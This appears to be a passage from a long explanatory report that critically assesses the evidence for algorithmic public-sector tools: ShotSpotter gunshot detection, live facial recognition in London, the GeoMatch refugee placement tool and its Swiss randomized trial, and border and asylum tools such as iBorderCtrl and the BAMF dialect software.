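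*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company's accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis because it largely skipped the validation tests that developers of forensic methods should run. In *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a campaign group, SoundThinking says it has published validation results and denies that its staff often mistake other loud noises for gunshots.

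### What officers found

The best-known outside figures come from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), which covers all 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, almost 100 a day. The police recorded an outcome for 41,830 alerts. They recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556, which is 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. About 2% of alerts were linked to a documented street stop. Some officers also cited the general frequency of alerts in an area as one of their reasons for stopping somebody there.

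New York's results were similar. Its city comptroller sampled eight months in 2022 and 2023 and found that police could not confirm between 80% and 92% of alerts as shootings, according to ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots*. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* shows that in June 2023, one of those months, officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771.

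The Chicago figure of 91% includes alerts that may have been real gunfire, so it isn't an error rate. People fire guns and drive off, revolvers don't eject their cartridge cases, and officers searching a dark street miss things. The inspector general also didn't compare the alerts with residents' 911 calls about gunfire, many of which probably turn up no evidence either. But the New York breakdown does count against the company's overall rate of 0.5%. Officers there judged 5% of the month's alerts to be unfounded, ten times that rate, and another 771 were unsettled. The true share of false alerts could be almost anywhere between that 5% and the 87% that officers didn't confirm.

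The low rate of evidence matters to a police chief whether or not the sounds were gunfire, because responding takes officers' time. About nine in ten Chicago alerts produced no recorded evidence of a gun crime. If each alert kept two officers busy for 20 minutes, the alerts took about 65 officer-hours a day.

### What the sensors changed

SoundThinking responds to the criticism that ShotSpotter does not reduce gun violence by calling this the "wrong expectation." That is a reasonable position for a company selling a system that alerts police to gunfire, provided it doesn't also market the system as a way to reduce shootings. In that case, it is fairer to test whether police arrive sooner, collect more evidence, solve more cases and save more victims.

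The broadest study, *Impact of ShotSpotter Technology on Firearm Homicides and Arrests Among Large Metropolitan Counties* (Doucette, Green and colleagues, 2021), followed 68 large American counties from 1999 to 2016, some with sensors and some without. It found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. However, county totals can hide local effects, because sensors usually cover only part of a city. If the covered streets had a fifth of a county's gun homicides and the sensors prevented one in ten of those, the county's total would fall by 2%, which a study of 68 counties could easily miss.

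In *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (2024), the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues compared the area covered by sensors with street segments and junctions elsewhere in the city. They weighted these places so that their combined earlier record of gun violence matched that of the covered area. After the sensors were installed, police collected more ballistic evidence in the covered area than in the comparison area, and residents made fewer calls about shots fired. Shootings did not change significantly. The fall in calls is hard to interpret, since people may stop phoning once they know that sensors are in place.

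Piza's team found much the same in Chicago. Officers got to the scene sooner and recovered more evidence, but shootings did not fall and the police did not solve more of them. The extra cartridge cases may not have helped because a cartridge case can link two shootings without identifying who fired in either, so detectives still need a witness.

Responding to gunshot alerts may slow the police response to other calls. Chicago's police districts received their sensors at different times, which allowed the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares to estimate the sensors' effect in a difference-in-differences study, *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*. After a district got sensors, police took about a minute longer to dispatch a car to urgent 911 calls and nearly two minutes longer to arrive. The delays were worst when few officers were on duty, which is consistent with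 alerts using up patrol time. SoundThinking says it is "not true" that ShotSpotter slows the response to 911 calls.

The strongest argument for gunshot sensors is that they can alert police to a victim when nobody has called. Surgeons in Camden, New Jersey, compared gunshot patients whose shootings had triggered an alert with those whose shootings had not. The first group reached hospital sooner, but the surgeons found no clear difference in deaths. The two groups also weren't alike, because sensors work best outdoors and detect a long burst of fire more easily than a single shot. In *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, Cook and Soliman (2024) also found quicker police responses during a 12-month pilot in North Carolina. The pilot covered only part of the city and included too few shootings to show whether the faster responses saved lives.

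### From a face to an arrest

Live facial recognition starts with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) compiles a new one no more than 24 hours before each deployment and deletes it afterwards. Cameras on a van or a lamppost film the street. The software compares each passing face with every photograph on the list, scores their similarity, and alerts officers if a score reaches a set threshold. The officers then compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person and check their identity.

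A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people on the list. A longer list produces more false alerts, because each extra photograph is another chance of a mistaken match. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the system under contract for the Met and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports its measurements of both kinds of error. Volunteers walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. Mansfield's team later replayed the footage against lists that included the volunteers.

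At the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognized people on the watchlist 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 people who were not on the watchlist when it held 10,000 photographs, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. The tenfold difference is consistent with each photograph adding the same risk of a false match, roughly 1.7 in 100 million.

### The same errors over two denominators

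Suppose, using invented numbers, that cameras scan 100,000 faces and produce 20 alerts, five of them wrong. The police can correctly report an error rate of 0.005%, because five of the 100,000 people scanned were wrongly flagged. A campaign group can also correctly report an error rate of 25%, because five of the 20 alerts were wrong. The police figure measures the risk to someone walking past, while the campaign group's figure measures how often an officer who receives an alert can expect it to be wrong.

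The second rate also depends on how many listed people walk past. If the van moves to a street where only five listed people trigger alerts, and the software makes the same five mistakes in another 100,000 faces, half the alerts are wrong. Neither rate measures how many listed people the cameras missed. If the system catches 89% of them, the 15 correct alerts in the first example imply that about 17 listed people walked past and the system missed two.

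Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, cites a case from Oxford Circus in February 2020. The case appears in the table alongside more recent police figures.

| Deployments | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong, as share of faces | Wrong, as share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.08% | 87.5% |
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
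| Greater Manchester, first five in the register, autumn 2025 | 49,735 | 14 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The choice of denominator matters much less now than it did in 2020. The Met still prefers the 0.0003% figure, but its false alerts are rare even as a share of alerts, at 0.56% for the calendar year 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The argument that most matches are wrong, which some critics still make, applies to an older system.

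Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 correct alerts from 180,000 faces. With so few alerts, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as 5%. The 100% figure also leaves out anyone on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognize.

### What each London test can show

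The London row of the table comes from the Metropolitan Police's annual report, published in October 2025. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the number of faces scanned, the ten false alerts and the 962 arrests, and Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, adds the figure of 203 deployments. None of the false alerts led to an arrest, and officers didn't stop four of the ten people. The Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives newer totals of more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned.

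Records like these can show how often the software wrongly flags somebody, as long as officers discover and log each mistake. Nobody knows how many listed people walked past unflagged, so measuring misses requires sending people known to be on the list through the crowd, as Mansfield did.

Mansfield's results also help to explain the Met's very low false alert rate. At one false alert per 6,000 faces, three million faces would have produced about 500, but the Met had ten. The Met typically sets its threshold at 0.64, where Mansfield found no false matches, even against a list of 178,000 photographs. The stricter setting must also miss more listed people, so the 89% figure probably overstates the share the system detects as the Met now runs it.

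The Met's account of whom the remaining errors affect is less convincing. Eight of the ten people it wrongly flagged were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time, and if 40% were, about 1% of the time. A proper test would also have to allow for the make-up of the watchlist. Mansfield found a significant imbalance against Black volunteers only at thresholds below 0.6, so the ten cases justify further monitoring but don't prove a fault.

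Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, studied how officers handle alerts, which the Met's totals and replayed footage reveal little about. To do this, the two University of Essex researchers, with outside funding, sat in the control rooms for six of the ten deployments in the Met's original trial. The system produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. The system had correctly identified eight of the 22 people they stopped and misidentified the other 14.

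The same six deployments yield several error rates, depending on the definition. Evaluators of the South Wales police trials counted the alerts that officers rejected, which here gives 38%. Identity checks showed that 64% of the completed stops were wrong. Only 19% of alerts were verifiably correct, but the other 81% were not necessarily wrong, because nobody checked the people whom officers had dismissed or lost. The finding that remains most relevant concerns human review, which police forces often cite as a safeguard. Officers had looked at both images before each of the 22 stops and were still wrong in 14 of them. They now have far fewer mistakes to catch, with only ten false alerts in a year.

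Fussey and Murray also found that a correct match could be pointless. Officers had to copy watchlist entries by hand from several databases, and some of the people they stopped had already been through the courts for the offence that put them on the list.

### Arrests as a measure of success

Just under half of the alerts in the Met's annual report led to an arrest, but the rest weren't all failures. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Checking on the other 27 may still have been worthwhile.

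Two recent deployments show that a low false alert rate is a poor measure of usefulness. In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture for six months from October 2025. More than 470,000 people walked past, the system made one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. They also had one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology. Both false alert rates were about 0.0002% of faces.

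The 173 arrests are not all extra arrests, since police would probably have caught some of these people anyway. The Met says that people it catches this way "may otherwise have remained unlawfully at large", which is plausible for the woman in Croydon who had been at large for more than 20 years. It is less clear for a man the cameras helped to catch over a rape allegation from the same winter, because detectives would presumably have been looking for him anyway. Police could estimate the number of extra arrests by putting a random half of eligible people on the watchlist and comparing how soon they caught each half. They would have to exclude the most dangerous suspects from the trial, since no force would leave them off a watchlist for a study.

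Most published figures stop at the immediate result of an alert, such as an arrest. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) is unusually detailed, giving the size of the watchlist and the number of faces for every session, but the final outcomes it records are only "arrest", "other" and "no action". In the first five sessions, all 14 alerts were correct and five led to arrests. The Met goes one step further and counts the people charged or cautioned.

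### Does live facial recognition reduce crime?

The Met says live facial recognition reduces crime. During the Croydon pilot, crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The release gives no figure for any comparison area. The force chose Croydon because it was a crime hot spot, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean. Every operation also brought specialist and neighbourhood officers onto the street, which may have reduced crime too.

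The cameras were also off nearly all the time. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests imply about 101 hours of operation, a little over 2% of the six months. Any large effect on crime would have to come from removing the people arrested, or from offenders staying away even when the cameras were off. Both are possible, and a comparison with similar town centres would have helped to test them. The force had not released its full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) appeared, but had promised information on the pilot in an annual report due around October 2026.

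Earlier British trials did not establish how useful live facial recognition is to the police. Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for testing this. South Wales Police ran 69 deployments between 2017 and 2020, and the Cardiff University team that evaluated them could not quantify any effect on crime prevention, according to Computer Weekly.

The abstract of a more favourable study, on American cities, reports that violent crime fell in cities whose police adopted facial recognition, and fell more in those that adopted it earlier. Deutscher Präventionstag, a German crime prevention organization, has republished the abstract. The researchers also checked that crime trends were parallel before adoption. But a police department that buys facial recognition may also hire analysts or install cameras in the same years, and checking earlier trends can't rule that out. The abstract does not mention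 live cameras, and American police mostly use facial recognition to identify a suspect from a photograph after a crime. That could deter offenders by making them easier to catch, but it is different from using a van to scan faces on a high street.

As of 2026, there appears to be no sound controlled study of whether live facial recognition reduces crime. The Met could run one fairly easily, since it already moves its vans between hot spots several times a week. It could list suitable sites, randomly choose which ones get the cameras each month, send the same number of officers to the others, and compare recorded crime between the two groups.

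## Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration, which runs the country's asylum system, has tested a placement tool called GeoMatch in a randomized trial. Apparently no police force has done this with live facial recognition. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed GeoMatch, which recommends where in a country newly arrived refugees should live, based on where similar people have found work. Swiss officials otherwise assign refugees to the 26 cantons more or less at random, and American agencies mostly send them wherever a local office has room, so the tool could plausibly help more refugees find work.

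### From a refugee's record to a recommended place

GeoMatch works in three steps, which Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues describe in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018). It first predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in every possible location, using a separate model for each one. Each model is trained on information such as the age, sex, nationality and language of refugees who went there earlier. Separate models can account for how well a person suits a particular place. Speaking French, for example, helps African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

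Authorities place families together, so the next step combines the predictions for each family. The 2018 version used the chance that at least one member finds work:

y = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

Here a₁ and a₂ are each member's predicted chance of finding work at that location. If a couple have chances of 30% and 20%, the result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. The formula assumes the two outcomes are independent, which is doubtful for a couple who share childcare. The Swiss authority instead chose a plain average of the adults' predicted chances, which would give 25%.

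An optimizer then looks for the set of placements with the highest total, within each location's quota. Suppose Zurich and Bern have one place each. One refugee has a 40% chance of finding work in Zurich and 38% in Bern, and another has 35% in Zurich and 20% in Bern. Sending the first to Zurich and the second to Bern gives 0.60 expected jobs. Swapping them gives 0.73, because the first refugee's chance falls by two points and the second's rises by 15. With fixed quotas, the benefit comes entirely from differences in how much each refugee's chances depend on the city. If Zurich were ten points better for everybody, swapping people between the two cities would not change the expected number of jobs.

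In practice, cases arrive one at a time, and an officer has to place each before knowing who comes next. The Swiss version simulated the likely future caseload and recommended the canton that would least disrupt the best overall plan. Using American records, Bansak and Paulson (2020) estimated in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* that placing people one by one could still raise employment by about 40%, close to the gain possible if all future arrivals were known. Their first method sent refugees to some towns in bursts, and a second evened out the flow with little loss in expected employment. The officer can override the software's recommendation.

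### The 2018 backtest

The 2018 paper estimated GeoMatch's benefit from past records in two countries. The American data covered 33,782 working-age refugees. The researchers trained the models on earlier arrivals, then simulated new placements for 919 people who had arrived in the third quarter of 2016 and had no family ties that determined where they went. Employment 90 days after arrival was 34% under the actual placements and an estimated 48% under the software's, a relative gain of about 41%. For Switzerland, they did the same for 888 people who had arrived in 2013. Employment in the third year was 15% under the actual placements and an estimated 26% under the software's, a relative gain of about 73%.

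The higher figure in each pair is a prediction, which the researchers made by using their models to estimate how people would have fared in places they never lived. Bansak and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the algorithm on new arrivals and called for a randomized trial. Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* omits that qualification and lists among the project's results that the approach "led to an increase by roughly 40–70%" in employment. Swissinfo's *Researchers say algorithms could help match refugees to jobs* more cautiously reported that employment could rise from 15% to 26%.

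### The winner's curse

The gain that a model predicts for its own recommendations can be inflated by errors in its predictions. Suppose a refugee has exactly the same chance of finding work in all 26 cantons, and the model's prediction for each canton is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of 26 such errors is, on average, about 1.98 standard deviations above zero. The canton with the highest prediction will therefore seem about 4 points better than a typical one, but sending the refugee there will not improve their chance of finding work.

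This is the winner's curse, in which choosing the option that looks best also selects favourable errors. The resulting bias does not average out over thousands of refugees, because the software picks a favourable error for each of them. The choice can still help. If the true differences between cantons also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the canton that looks best will seem about 5.6 points better than average, and about half of that advantage will be real.

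The usual remedy is to choose placements with one model and evaluate them with another, trained on separate records. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can fail. Suppose refugees with little schooling are 10 percentage points less likely than average to find work in either of two towns, but nearly all past refugees went to the first. The records then barely show whether the disadvantage is general or specific to that town. Models usually shrink uncertain estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise, so a model may attribute 5 points to low schooling in general and 5 to low schooling in the first town. It will then predict a disadvantage of only 5 points in the second town and recommend sending people with little schooling there. A second model, trained on separate records that also include few refugees in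 the second town, will make the same mistake and wrongly confirm the predicted gain.

To estimate how large the problem might be, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American data, with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees. Each person's chance of work was the average of a personal score and a location score, so moving to a given location changed everyone's chances by the same amount. Because every location was full, rearranging people could not raise total employment. They applied the 2018 paper's algorithm and evaluation method to 1,000 new refugees, and repeated this 250 times. The estimated gains were around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

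Bastani and colleagues say that this does not prove GeoMatch ineffective. Nor can anyone correct the 2018 results by subtracting the 60%, because the size of the bias changed with the type of model and the details of the simulation. But the simulation does show that a backtest gain of 41% could appear even if the software did nothing. Similar model-based evaluations are common, and appeared in 53 of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions.

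### Counting only the lucky matches

Bastani's team sent its criticism to GeoMatch's developers before publishing in February 2026. The developers replied that May with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-estimates the American gains by inverse probability weighting. This method needs no predictions of how people would have done elsewhere. It uses only the refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them:

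V = Σ (Yᵢ / πᵢ) ÷ Σ (1 / πᵢ)

Both sums include only refugees whose actual location happened to match the algorithm's choice. Yᵢ is 1 if refugee i found work and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the agency would have sent that refugee to that location. V estimates what the employment rate would have been if every refugee had been placed where the algorithm chose. Dividing by πᵢ corrects for the small number of matches in places that receive few refugees.

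The weights avoid the winner's curse but make the estimate very noisy. Suppose there are four matches, two in a city that takes 10% of refugees and two in a town that takes 2%. Each match in the city gets a weight of 10, and each match in the town gets a weight of 50. If one person in each place finds work, the estimate is 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. If the person in the town had not found work, the estimate would be 10 ÷ 120, or about 8%.

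On the 2018 paper's models and a full year of its test data, inverse probability weighting estimates a gain of 14.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), compared with 13.2 points under the original approach. A hybrid method the developers also tried, which uses the lucky matches to correct the model's predictions, estimates 9.6 points (interval −4.5 to 23.6). Across ten combinations of data, models and settings, the gains estimated by inverse probability weighting ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and four of the ten intervals included zero.

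Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models may be conservative enough to understate how much places differ, in which case the true gain could exceed the prediction. They may be right, but their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. All ten estimates are positive, which makes a complete absence of benefit less likely, but they come from overlapping groups of refugees at one agency and so are far from independent. An interval from −0.4 to 28.8 is also compatible with a true gain of 5 points, which would make more than half of the original 13 illusory. The reply also depends on the agency's past placements having been close to random, and it provides no evidence about the Swiss claim of 15% to 26%.

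### The Swiss trial

The trial ran from January 2020 to June 2023, and its results appeared in September 2026. At the outset, the migration authority hoped for a significant increase in employment within two to three years, a spokesman said, according to Swissinfo. The participants already had protection in Switzerland and had no family or medical reason to live in a particular canton. People in this group made up about a third of placements among adults in the fast-track asylum procedure.

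When an officer entered a case, a computer randomly showed either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton chosen at random from the available places. The screen looked the same either way, so officers could not favour the algorithm's choices. Refugees also did not know which method had been used, so they could not try harder because an algorithm had picked their canton. Officers followed the suggestion shown in 97% of cases in both groups, and only about 5% of cases had a member who moved to another canton within three years.

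The trial also used mirrored quotas. The authority split each canton's places into two identical sets, one for each group, and balanced the main nationalities across cantons in the same way. Without this, GeoMatch could have filled the places in the strongest job markets, left the weaker ones to the control group, and looked successful without creating any jobs. In the end, no canton's share of cases differed between the groups by more than 0.8 percentage points.

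The table gives the main results for the 2,000 cases, a case being a family or a single person.

| Outcome | Control group | Gain in points | 95% interval | Planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work over three years (main outcome) | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 | Yes |
| Any adult worked at some point | 60.9% | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 | Yes |
| Any adult in work in month 36 | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.3 | No |
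| Any adult held one job for six months | 40.2% | 5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 | No |
| Share of months in work, 2022–2023 placements only | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 | No |

The main result is a gain of about 10% over the control group, or roughly three-quarters of a month's extra work per adult over three years. It only just reaches statistical significance. When Bansak and colleagues count each adult once, rather than each case, the gain is 1.95 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.0. The difference between the two analyses is not substantive, and several other methods give nearly the same estimate. But the trial was small for an effect of this size, with a standard error of about 1.1 points and 80% power only for gains of about 3 points or more. The researchers had agreed the number of cases with the authority without calculating power. If the true gain is 2.2 points, the trial had roughly an even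 chance of detecting it, and with power that low, the estimate may well be too high.

The team registered its analysis plan in March 2023, more than three years after the trial began but before it had received the linked employment data, which makes the late registration less of a problem. The distinction in the table's last column is important because the two planned employment outcomes show the smallest gains, and the larger gains all come from analyses that the team added later.

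Timing is a reasonable explanation for part of this. Refugees in Switzerland rarely work at first, and the control group was in work for only 7% of months in the first year. A placement cannot do much good in that period, so averaging over all three years dilutes any later benefit. A gap that opened after the first year and widened steadily to 5.2 points by month 36 would average about 1.7 points over the whole period, which is close to the main result. The 5.2 points therefore look believable, though less secure than a planned outcome would be. The paper also reports the added measures that showed no significant gain, such as the time until the first job.

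### Refugees placed during the pandemic

The first refugees in the trial arrived in their cantons just before COVID-19 closed restaurants and hotels, where many newly arrived refugees find work. The models had been trained on data from people who looked for jobs in normal times. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training data and the conditions of use distribution shift. Retraining the models about every three months could not fix the problem quickly, because training used three-year outcomes, which were not available until 2023 for refugees placed in 2020.

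The gain in months worked was indistinguishable from zero for people placed in 2020 and 2021, and 3.9 points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift, which they had warned about in their plan. They also found that the model's ranking of cantons matched actual employment better in the later years. But the comparison between years was not in the plan, and the evidence for a difference is moderate. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the true effects were equal) is 0.039 or 0.070, depending on whether they adjust for the refugees' characteristics.

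The results for month 36 complicate the explanation. The gain was 5.2 points for everyone and 5.5 for the 2022–2023 group, which implies about 4.7 for those placed during the pandemic. If the model had sent those people to the wrong cantons, they should still have been behind three years later. It seems at least as likely that they went to suitable cantons and had to wait for the jobs to return, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. The paper summarizes its findings as a rise in employment of roughly 10–20%, but only the lower end of that range comes from the planned analysis of all cases.

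### Why the trial found less than the backtest

The 2018 backtest predicted a gain of 11 percentage points. The most comparable figure from the trial is the share of individual adults in work in month 36, which rose by 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. That is a little under half the predicted gain, which lies outside the interval.

The shortfall is much larger in relative terms, with a gain of 10% in the trial against 73% in the backtest, mostly because the baselines differed. Only 15% of the people in the backtest had jobs, compared with about 45% of the trial's control group. Even if the trial had delivered the full 11 points, the relative gain would have been 25%.

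The tool in the trial was also more restricted than the one in the backtest. The backtested tool could send as many people of one nationality to a canton as the total quota allowed, which let it take advantage of shared language and existing communities. The trial's nationality quotas largely ruled that out. This probably limited the tool's effect on employment, since earlier Swiss research found that refugees' employment over five years more than doubles when they are placed on the side of the language border where they speak the language. The backtested tool also used more information about each person and placed a whole year's arrivals at once, while the tool in the trial placed cases as they came and had only half of the places available.

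These restrictions and the winner's curse would both make the trial's gain smaller than the prediction, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The results for the 2022–2023 group favour the developers. The deployed models predicted a gain of 3.0 points from the placements people actually received, and the measured gain was 3.9. A severe winner's curse would have put the prediction well above the result. However, the tool did best in this group, and the models also predicted a gain for the pandemic group, whose months in work did not detectably rise.

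The analysis plan described any gain in the trial as a "lower bound" for what a less constrained version of the tool could achieve, and added that finding no gain would not rule out a gain from that version. By that logic, no result could have counted against the tool. The tool was constrained in the trial, but the claim that a freer version would do better is still only a prediction, and the last prediction of that kind was more than twice the measured gain.

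More information about refugees may help less than the developers expect. *Beyond Proxy Variables*, by Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern, who worked outside the GeoMatch team, compared GeoMatch's predictors with a richer set on German survey data. Adding facts that officials could collect on arrival, such as work experience and whether somebody has children, made the predictions more accurate. GeoMatch's predictors were also worse at identifying which women and which Iraqi-born refugees would find work. But the paper describes the resulting placements only as no worse, not as better. That makes sense, because work experience, if it helps equally everywhere, improves the forecast without changing who should go where.

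### Whether a small gain is worth having

A small effect can justify a tool that costs very little. Bansak and colleagues value each extra month of work at 1,950 Swiss francs to the government and assume running costs of 50 francs per adult. With 0.7 extra months of work per adult, the benefit is about 27 times the running cost. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed 50 francs and leaves out the cost of developing and installing the software. But even if the true effect were a fifth of the estimate, the savings would still be about five times the running costs.

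The paper's comparison with language training is less convincing. It sets GeoMatch's 4.6-point gain in month 36 beside the 4.2-point rise in full-time-equivalent employment from a Danish reform that added about 430 hours of lessons. But the Danish figure is an average over 18 years, and nobody yet knows whether GeoMatch's effect lasts into a fourth year.

### The developers as evaluators

The trial is not independent in its design or analysis. Kirk Bansak and Jens Hainmueller, who wrote GeoMatch's core algorithm, designed and analysed the trial with Dominik Hangartner, who leads the project with them. Other colleagues helped with the design. The same funders paid for the tool and the evaluation.

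The answers on data and publication are better. The employers who reported the jobs had no reason to care which canton the algorithm recommended. Other researchers can apply to the authority for the data, and the team has promised to publish its code. The Swiss government did not pay the researchers for the tool, but the authority controlled the records, which could have given it some leverage over what was published.

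The developers had little room to influence the main result, since a computer assigned the cases and the plan specified which outcome to measure. Their interest in the tool's success is more likely to have affected how they present the result, such as the 10–20% range and the claim that the test was conservative. *Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026), a broader review of 181 publications, includes better placement among the policies that the available cost evidence favours. Its abstract cites the randomized finding without mentioning how close it came to zero. A second trial by people not involved in GeoMatch would be more useful than further analysis of the first.

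### GeoMatch in other countries

The American agency that supplied the backtest data, now called Global Refuge, later used GeoMatch. Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement* reports that staff feel more confident they have considered the important factors, and that the software helps them avoid overloading any one site. These benefits are useful to an agency but are not evidence that more refugees found work.

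In the Netherlands, the asylum reception agency COA uses advice from GeoMatch to choose which of 35 labour market regions to place a refugee in. An employee makes the decision, according to *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024) in the government's Algorithm Register. Researchers at Utrecht University obtained internal documents through freedom of information requests and disputed the official claims of effectiveness. Alajak, Burnazoğlu and colleagues argue in *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (2026) that the system puts total employment ahead of individual opportunity, risks discriminating by ethnicity, sex or marital status, and leaves refugees and staff less able to contest a placement.

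The first of these criticisms follows from the software's design. A refugee sent to Bern so that someone else can go to Zurich is worse off by the software's own prediction, and nobody consults her. The Swiss trial found higher employment across most of the distribution, but it cannot show how many individuals lost out. The Dutch study examined documents and did not compare employment with and without the tool, so it does not show whether GeoMatch helps people there find work.

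COA intends to expand the system anyway, and it could soon match thousands of people a year, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*. The Swiss result gives some reason to expect a benefit, but it comes from a different country with different quotas, and the people studied were mostly young men from Afghanistan and Turkey. COA could test for a benefit itself by randomizing the recommendations as it expands the system.

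## Border, asylum and detention tools that have had no trial

Everyone in the Swiss placement trial already had permission to stay. Other migration tools help officials decide whom to believe, detain or admit, and mistakes there harm people far more than a poorly chosen canton does. The evidence on these tools comes mostly from project statements, audits and documents that researchers obtained through information requests. There is also a good quasi-experiment on the American detention score.

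### A lie detector for travellers

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that built a prototype lie detector for border checks. Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector* reports pilots in Greece, Hungary and Latvia between 2016 and 2019. A traveller logged on at home, uploaded a passport image and answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed their face. Software called Silent Talker looked for tiny movements that supposedly accompany lying. A human guard made the final decision at the border.

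According to Techdirt's *EU-Funded Automated Deception Detection Border Security Project Concludes* (2023), the iBorderCtrl project's website promised faster crossings and more security, but its FAQ conceded that the system could not be 100% accurate, which is true of any test. Patrick Breyer's *Transparency complaint against secret EU surveillance research "iBorderCtrl"* says that the only scientific assessments came from Manchester Metropolitan University, a member of the project whose scientists had patented the technology and were selling it. Breyer is a politician and a committed opponent of the project who sued for its files. The court let the EU withhold many of the details to protect commercial interests.

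Laboratory accuracy would be a poor guide to performance at a border, because volunteers told to lie risk nothing, and travellers may be nervous even when they are honest.

As with facial recognition, the share of alerts that are wrong depends partly on how many of the people checked are real targets. If 100 of 10,000 travellers lie, and the software correctly classifies 80% of liars and 80% of honest people, it flags 80 liars and 1,980 honest travellers, so 96% of its flags are wrong. In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a journalist tried the system and got a false positive. That result would be unsurprising if the software wrongly flagged 20% of honest travellers, but one case can't establish an error rate.

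### Recognizing a dialect over the phone

Germany's asylum office, the BAMF, uses software to check where applicants come from. FragDenStaat's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, a copy of the office's internal instructions, says staff can ask for a speech sample by phone if an applicant has no valid passport or they doubt the applicant's account. The software compares the sample with a database of recordings, assigns the speech to a region and produces a report for the file. Another instruction, FragDenStaat's *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, describes the tool as optional assistance and says it should make asylum decisions more valid.

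In 2017, members of the German parliament questioned the government about the use of accent-recognition software by the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) (Bundestag, *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, 2017). Mrkaja, in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025), judged the office's digital tools expensive, error-prone and rarely helpful.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones here too, if most applicants are honest. If 1,000 Syrians and 50 people from elsewhere all say they are Syrian, software that is right 90% of the time for both groups would contradict 100 of the Syrians and 45 of the others. Each false alarm gives an official a reason to disbelieve someone who has no passport and whose asylum claim may depend on where they are from. In 2022 the researcher Derya Ozkul filed an information request, *BAMF's use of Language and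 Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS)*, partly to find out whether applicants could object to a wrong result and ask for a linguist.

The office could measure accuracy fairly easily by running the software on applicants who have valid passports. This would probably overstate the tool's accuracy somewhat, since people without papers may more often come from remote areas or minorities whose dialects are scarce in the database. The test also wouldn't show whether officials decide better with the reports than without them.

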